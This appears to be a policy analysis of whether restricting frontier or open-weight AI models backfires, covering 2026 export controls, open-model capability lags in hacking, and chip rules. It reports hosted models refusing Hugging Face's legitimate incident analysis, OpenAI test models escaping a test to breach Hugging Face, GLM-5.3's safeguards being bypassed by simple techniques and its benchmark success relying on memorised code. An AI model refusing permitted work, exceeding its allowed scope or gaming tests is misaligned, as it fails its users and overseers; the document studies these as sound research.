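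Each of the 2,048 points is a combination of values for thirteen inputs, including the two substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of deployment. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. It is the best option at 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. It is also the best option at 25.3% of the points in the quarter where attackers are slowest relative to defenders, but only 12.9% in the quarter where they are fastest.

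Commey calls the inputs illustrative and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. The results also depend heavily on the ranges an analyst allows. Controlled access wins at only 7.7% of the points with narrower ranges, but at 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most, such as how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, or how much harm comes from people who could act only because a model was public.

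A low score for controlled access also doesn't mean that it increased attacks. Commey assigns each policy a flow of general benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control, and gives controlled access 0.08 a year against 0.34 for safeguarded open weights. The ranking depends heavily on the size of that difference. Controlled access wins at 31.5% of the points in the quarter where the extra benefits of release are smallest, and at 6.5% in the quarter where they are largest. Much of the model's case against control is therefore that openness is useful, which is a good argument but doesn't show that restriction helps attackers.

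### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order that led Anthropic to shut down its best models in June 2026 allows a rough check on the theory. Three days before the order, Anthropic had launched Fable 5, which was open to the public, and the more capable Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and to access to them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

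The controls lasted 18 days. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. The department dropped the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 began to return the next day with an additional classifier, a program that screens requests. Anthropic found that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocked the technique that had alarmed officials. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

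Whether the order hurt defenders more than attackers depends partly on what prompted it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen this technique find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. Tech Policy Press describes the reason for the order as contested and mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

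If Anthropic's account is complete, attackers already had substitutes for the capability, and the order mainly inconvenienced legitimate users, including institutions in about 15 countries that had been using Mythos to look for security holes through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and a substitute for one demonstrated technique doesn't replace everything Mythos could do. If a hostile group had got into Mythos, cutting off access for 18 days may have prevented some harm. The public evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or legitimate users lost more.

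### Who gained from the shutdown

The evidence about customers is better. The most visible winner was Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, which released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% the following Monday. The company said publicly that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment."

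*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, tracked shares of tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

That conclusion is too strong. GLM-5.2 appeared in the same week that Fable 5 disappeared, and a capable new model at a tenth of Fable's price would have attracted users anyway. The comparison also exaggerates the effect because it starts from the week of the order, which included Fable's launch. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% the week before. Because total traffic on OpenRouter was growing quickly, Anthropic's traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June, before it launched its two best models, to about 5.6 trillion in the last week,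 when both were switched off. GLM's starting share of zero also looks doubtful, because the post's daily figures for an older GLM model imply a share between 1% and 2% before the order.

Chinese models were also well ahead on OpenRouter before any of this happened. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a Chinese share of about 61% as evidence that a strategy of denial has failed, but Gülen (2026) reported the same percentage in February, four months before the order, in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*. The earlier chip controls may have contributed to that share, as Graylin and Rosenwasser argue, but so did low prices, and the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Token share is also a poor measure of commercial success. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounts for roughly half of the spending.

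Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to the open model that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published soon after the order, and to a new model from the Japanese company Sakana, and say the timing was no coincidence. The publicity may have been timed to the order, but developers don't build such models in a few days, so the order can at most have affected when and how they released them. Some of the displaced demand may have gone to OpenAI rather than to less governed models. Gordon reports that Japan suggested turning to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, and OpenAI's share on OpenRouter grew that month from 2.9% to 4.5%.

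The shutdown seems to have given Z.ai excellent publicity and probably some customers. The traffic figures don't show that attackers gained, that those customers would otherwise have stayed with Anthropic, or that they left for good.

### Depending on access that another country can revoke

The lesson other governments drew may outlast any change in traffic. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that countries without a frontier developer now know they can lose that access in days. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable and Mythos without warning or contractual remedy. French President Emmanuel Macron said publicly that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

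The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries in this position may turn from American AI, probably to Chinese models. CEPA, another Washington think tank, has argued that customers in Europe and Asia are already looking for less erratic suppliers.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe, a close ally, pay for its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The parallel supports the idea that customers look for alternatives when a supplier can cut them off. It also suggests that finding them takes many years, so a few weeks of data from June 2026 are unlikely to confirm or refute the idea.

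Building an alternative is harder with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and they doubt that most states could train competitive models at the leaders' pace. They instead recommend measures including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic capacity to run models, shared regional projects and open-weight models as a hedge. Open-weight models are an imperfect hedge, because China could restrict its companies' future releases just as the United States restricted Anthropic's.

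This kind of backfiring comes largely from how the government acted. It published no criteria, gave no notice and at first made no exceptions for allies. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Clear rules and guarantees for allies would give foreign governments less reason to leave, although they would still depend on Washington to some degree and have some incentive to end that dependence.

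### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident the following month is better evidence that controls can obstruct defenders. Between 9 and 13 July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. To work out what the intruder had done, the company's staff gave a log of more than 17,000 events to commercially hosted frontier models, but the models refused to analyse it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

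Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part" of Hugging Face's analysis of the hack. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, from reaching an outside company.

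The incident fits the self-defeat version well in one respect, because a safeguard against hacking stopped people who were responding to a hack, while no usage policy restrained the attacker. The incident may also be connected to the June order, since Fable had returned less than two weeks before it with stricter screening of cybersecurity requests. But no published account attributes the refusals to the new classifier, and people had complained even before the order that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

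In other respects, the case doesn't fit the argument that restriction backfires. The attacker had not found a substitute for a withheld model. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking ability, with their safeguards reduced. The models included an internal prototype that nobody outside the company could use. Publishing more models would not have stopped the attack, but isolating the test better might have. A provider's restriction on use held up the investigators, not a law or a limit on release.

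After the refusals, Hugging Face found an adequate substitute during the investigation, which suggests that λD can be high for some defenders. But Hugging Face has unusual expertise and its own powerful computers, so a hospital or a town council might have fared much worse. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work or how long it takes to get a refusal overridden, and that no controlled comparison shows how much difference GLM-5.2 made. The harm from the delay is also unknown.

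Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. Commey suggests that providers offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have verified, with isolated workspaces and records that a reviewer can check afterwards. Either remedy would leave the restrictions on everyone else in place. Self-hosting depends on good open-weight models, so the episode is a stronger argument against a general ban on those models than against safeguards on closed ones.

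### Testing "The Open-Weight Paradox"

Gomes (2026) argues most fully, in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, that restriction makes AI use harder to monitor. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects three results if governments severely restrict open-weight models without providing a supervised alternative: people will use AI through informal channels, countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers outside Western regulation. AI use would then move from places where auditors can see some of it to places where they can see very little.

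This is plausible, and Gomes offers several pieces of evidence for it. None of them measures what happened after a government restricted open-weight models.

The most concrete evidence that restriction backfires is the smuggling of advanced chips. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors in about eight months. The case proves that some buyers evade chip controls, but it doesn't show how many chips would have reached them without the controls. That number might well have been far larger, so the controls may still have greatly reduced the supply. Chips also have to be moved physically, so smuggling them is weak evidence of where the users of a forbidden model would go.

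Gomes also notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. These facts support the futility version because they make a restriction harder to enforce. But they aren't evidence that restriction causes displacement, since the models multiplied while people were free to publish and download them.

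The last item is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in the spring of 2025, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey does involve bans and what people did under them, but the bans were workplace rules, and a company where three people ignored them counted the same as one where everybody did. To find out whether the bans backfired, one would need to know how much employees used the tools before and after, and whether the hidden use did more damage than the open use it replaced.

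Attackers don't automatically move to unsupervised models when they could. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's own coding agent against about thirty organisations. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1 eight months earlier, but the attackers chose a closed model, disguised the purpose of the work, and were monitored by a provider that eventually caught them. This is only one case, and open-weight models have improved since then.

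Gomes's thesis is narrower than the title suggests, because it applies only to restriction "without governed alternatives". Gomes expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep a larger share of users where auditors can see them. The paper also proposes two fairly ambitious restrictions, controls built into chips and an international body modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate.

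The best evidence for this case concerns who would be harmed by restriction. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the specialised processors AI needs, according to a 2024 study that Gomes cites. Institutions elsewhere can download a small open-weight model and adapt it to their own language and needs on their existing machines, but they could not train a replacement if it became unavailable. A ban that covered such models would take them away from a health ministry in a poor country long before it hindered a foreign intelligence service.

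## How far widely available models trail the best ones

The usual reply to the objection is that it does not account for the gap between the models anyone can download and the best ones. The best open-weight models match what the best closed models could do some months earlier, so when a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, defenders and governments have time to act before everybody has it. The strength of this reply depends on how much time they have, and published estimates range from about two months to about ten.

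### AISI's tests of hacking ability

The most detailed public measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has tracked the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. It took two open-weight models that might have led the field when they came out, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well.

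They first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks are within reach of someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security. Another 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten, and the last eight usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

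AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

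AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. The new range describes GLM-5.2. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier when it was released. But GLM-5.2's figure is the one that matters, because attackers can choose the best model available.

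The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but extra attempts help little if the model keeps failing at the same step.

AISI acknowledged several limits to the study. Its staff made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them, and they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, the test doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan. The results cover only hacking and do not predict whether open-weight models will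 repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

### Why the estimates differ

Three months after AISI's study, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It used an index of hacking ability on which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index and estimated a gap of about three months.

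Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot posted Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. None had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had reached 93 days. The lag at release is the better figure for the reply to the objection, because it measures how long the capability stayed out of general circulation, though 64 days is less reassuring than 93.

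The choice of test matters at least as much as the method of counting. For example, several groups measured GLM-5.2 with different tests. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed the model both overall and on hacking.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag at release |
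|---|---|---|
| General index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking, several benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

These rows don't fit a rule such as "hacking lags more than general ability", partly because developers choose what to train for. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, whereas Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A general index would not show the effect of either decision on hacking ability.

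Public tests also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 standard tests and finds a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that models were trained on the public questions or similar material. The security company Irregular found something similar when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs the model had already found the flaw by other means, and Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. The figure therefore does not show that GLM-5.3's skill is fake, but it does mean that a high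 score on familiar code is weak evidence of what a model can do with unfamiliar code.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing than AISI's comparison suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of three months from October 2025 and one of four months from May 2026, both for general ability. *How far behind are open models?* places the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* places the largest, 9.8 months, a month earlier, with DeepSeek's V3. A single strong release or a change of test can reverse the apparent trend. No single set of questions works for the whole period, because developers replace old benchmarks as models outgrow them.

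Months are a poor unit when progress speeds up, because the gap in ability can widen while the lag in months stays the same. Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of human work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks roughly half as long as the frontier models can. With a doubling time D and a lag L, open models can handle tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long as the frontier models can. If task length doubles every 9.8 months, the average pace since 2019, a six-month lag leaves open models at 65% of the frontier's task length. At the recent pace, the same lag leaves them at 48%.

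Extra computing can make up some of the difference. In the same study, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers raised its token limit from two million to ten million, a gain equal to about ten months of progress at the recent pace. If open-weight models respond in the same way, an attacker who runs a cheap one for longer could match what a frontier model does in a short run, although the frontier model's user can also run it for longer.

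### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The best test of the reply is what happened after a sudden jump in what the best models could do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Anthropic described it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders.

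Some commentators thought open-weight models had caught up by June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote that they had closed the gap and that "the genie is out of the bottle". SecureWorld announced in the headline of its *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. But finding a bug is only the start of an attack, and tests of the later stages did not show that open-weight models had caught up.

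In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a stronger model than GLM-5.2 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

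Average scores don't show that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. That should worry defenders, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. The two most reliable closed models completed all the steps in six and seven attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Still, open-weight models had clearly not matched the April jump by late July.

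GLM-5.3 came much closer. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights a little under five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

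Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making a rival's free model look dangerous. On the other hand, a company gains little commercially by admitting that a free model rivals its own. Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 came near Mythos Preview without fully equalling it:

- Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes Anthropic's own results in those weaker terms.
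- Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was its best result for an open-weight model, but it had seen closed models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders.
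- Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months, if one counts back from the release of the weights, puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of about February, before Mythos Preview. If one counts back from mid-October, when the estimate appeared, it puts the model level with the frontier of March or April.

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had most of Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits about five months later, but was weaker at long attacks. People who declared the debate over in June were about two months too early, which mattered to anyone using those months to fix software. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic had already released the more capable Mythos 5 to some customers.

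### Downloading Kimi K3 and running it

A company can sell access to a model before it lets anyone download the weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days Kimi K3 worked like a closed model, and Moonshot could still have cancelled the release of the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company followed the same order with that model, which went on sale on 23 October with a promise of weights by 4 November. This short interval is the last chance to stop a model from spreading, and in July the British and American testers used it to assess Kimi K3.

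Few people could run Kimi K3's weights once they had them, though a well-funded criminal group could. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold the weights, and running the model takes more memory still.

The teenager can instead rent the model from a hosting company, which could monitor its customers but may not. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to develop attacks on the Firefox browser, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked them. They had described the work as a security exercise, but an attacker could do that too.

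Size is also an unreliable barrier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, yet is better at hacking. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. The lag therefore depends on the attacker. A state can use a new capability within months of its appearance in a closed model, while someone who wants to run it privately at home may have to wait up to a year.

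### Capabilities that nobody outside the company has

Most of these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and there is good evidence that they keep such models. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an internal prototype. Mythos Preview was also unavailable to the public, so Raschka's rule excludes it from the frontier, even though officials feared its spread more than any other model's.

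The best models are therefore further ahead than the published figures imply, by an amount that only the laboratories know. This strengthens the reply to the futility version of the objection, because a capability that exists only inside one company has not spread. But a secret lead doesn't help outside defenders, such as hospitals, prepare. They can start only when the developer gives them access or at least warns them, and if that happens on the day of the public launch, they gain nothing from the months before.

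### What a few months are worth

In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, named the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare. Like the head start in Commey's model, the buffer helps only if defenders have their protection in place before it ends.

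Defenders can do a lot before widely available models catch up with the best ones. In the months after Mythos Preview, the organisations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, though that figure doesn't measure how many fixes were installed.

One reply is that a few months is too short to patch many systems. Browsers update themselves, but much of the equipment that runs buildings and factories does not. An industry commentator quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to systems such as old security cameras, door controls and heating equipment, whose owners often don't know what they have and follow "sparse patching schedules". This is only one person's opinion, but it is plausible.

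The share of systems fixed within a given time depends heavily on the kind of system. Suppose owners install fixes at a steady rate, so that the share fixed after L months is 1 − e^(−L/m), where m is the average number of months to install a fix. The values of m below are only illustrations.

| Average time to install a fix | Fixed after 5 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99.3% | 99.9% |
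| 12 months | 34% | 44% |
| 60 months | 8% | 11% |

A five-month lag is ample time to fix the systems in the top row but nearly useless for those in the bottom row. The rejoinder is right about the bottom row, where owners would do better to disconnect the equipment from the internet than to wait for fixes. Restriction could still help in the middle row, where lengthening the lag by two months would protect another tenth of the systems. Whether chip controls or limits on release can lengthen it is a separate question.

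Fixing software can also help attackers. When the makers of an open-source program publish a fix, they reveal where the flaw was, and attackers can study it before the update reaches users. Ament and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.3 and produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each took about $1,000 of computing, not counting more than $100,000 spent on preparation and experiments. Similar attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed. The benefit of using the buffer to publish thousands of fixes therefore depends on how quickly the updates go out. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow, and advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

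### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Data that nobody has yet published could resolve most of this disagreement. Testers would first have to measure the lag separately for each dangerous ability instead of inferring it from a general index. Nearly all the detailed work so far is on hacking. For biology there is little beyond an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that evaluation placed GLM-5.2 "a few months" behind closed models on both hacking and biology tasks. A lag of the same length might well have a different value in biology, since developing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

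Tests comparing open-weight models with the best ones should use private questions, and testers should be free to strip the open-weight model's safeguards and retrain it as a determined attacker would. They should also report the cost of running the model, because a capability that needs a data centre has spread less than one that needs a laptop. Outsiders can currently only guess how far ahead laboratories' internal models are. To find out, governments would need laboratories to disclose when an internal model first passed each test.

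The most useful missing figure is how long operators of hospitals, water systems and power grids take to install an urgent fix, which could be compared directly with the lag. Investigators would also have to record which models attackers used. Five months of warning helped defenders a good deal if attacks of the kind that Mythos Preview made possible became more common only after August 2026, but much less if criminals were already carrying them out in May with stolen access or older tools.

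## Whether leaky controls still reduce harm

Another reply is that a control can reduce harm even if many attackers get round it, because the added cost or delay deters the less determined. Someone who thinks restrictions are futile can accept this and still doubt that it matters, because the people deterred may not be the ones who do the damage.

### Ten skilled groups and a thousand opportunists

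Suppose that ten sophisticated groups would each do 100 units of harm a year with a new AI capability, and that 1,000 opportunistic attackers would each do one unit. Each category would do 1,000 units, for a total of 2,000. A government then introduces a control that leaves the capability with 90% of the groups but only 10% of the opportunists. The harm falls to 900 + 100 = 1,000 units, half the original total, even though nine of the ten sophisticated groups still have the capability.

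Now suppose that each group would do 1,000 units instead of 100. The total without the control is 11,000 units, and the same control reduces it to 9,000 + 100 = 9,100, a cut of only 17%. In general, if the sophisticated groups would do a share s of the harm, the control removes this fraction of it:

0.1s + 0.9(1 − s) = 0.9 − 0.8s

The cut is 90% if opportunists would do all the harm and 10% if they would do none.

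A control that prevents only a small percentage of harm can still prevent a lot of it. In the second case the control prevents 1,900 units, nearly twice as many as in the first. If it costs the same in both cases, it is better value in the second, even though it prevents a smaller percentage of the harm there.

The control could also backfire more easily in the second case. If it weakened defenders, each remaining attack would do more damage. Damage per attack would have to double in the first case before the control made things worse overall, but a 21% rise would be enough in the second. The self-defeat version is therefore much more plausible where a few capable groups do most of the harm, which fits Commey's finding that controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe.

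The two kinds of attacker in the example may not be separate in practice. A sophisticated group that sells finished hacking tools to opportunists restores much of the capability the control denied them. AI can also change how much harm each kind causes. If a model lets an unskilled person do what only a skilled group could do before, opportunists cause a larger share of the harm, and keeping access difficult becomes more valuable. Nobody has measured these shares for AI-assisted attacks, so neither side can assume the shares that favor its argument.

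### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published an unusually direct measurement of a partial control. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company found that the model was steadily getting better at hacking, though nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the two sources Moonshot identified: security material mixed into the general training data, and security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

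It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin.

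The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement over Kimi K3, which suggests that most of the hacking ability came with general programming skill. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot. The cuts therefore lowered the best score available among open models by at most 4.8 points. A sophisticated group could probably recover some of the lost skill by fine-tuning the model on its own hacking data.

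The control seems to have had few downsides. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But defenders lose the same skills as attackers, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, argues that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

Moonshot said it wanted only to keep open weights from pushing the limits of hacking ability, and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A small cut may be enough for that, but it does very little to keep a capable hacking tool from criminals while DeepSeek publishes a better one. It would do more if DeepSeek and Z.ai made similar cuts, and Maier suggests at least asking other developers to publish the same comparison.

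### Renting American chips from abroad

Chip controls work more slowly and affect whole companies. Since October 2022 the United States has increasingly restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres in other countries and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent anyone from using remote computing in third countries to get around the restrictions.

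Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors provide. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Citing the risk of diversion, the government also required licences for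 advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

The rule had effects almost immediately. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia processors in Indonesia, and that Tencent expected a delay to its own model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who told Reuters that Moonshot expects to go a year or longer between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses overseas computing entirely. It adds that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but that the rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions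 are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months.

Longer intervals between releases would matter even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. A developer's latest model is on average half an interval old, so lengthening the interval from six months to twelve adds three months to that developer's average lag. Because Moonshot publishes its weights, the delay would also affect everyone who downloads them. A control on a few Chinese companies could therefore hold back opportunistic attackers worldwide, provided no other developer releases a comparable open-weight model in the meantime.

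These are forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access. Developers are also adapting. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. If that is true, Z.ai can do more with the chips it has.

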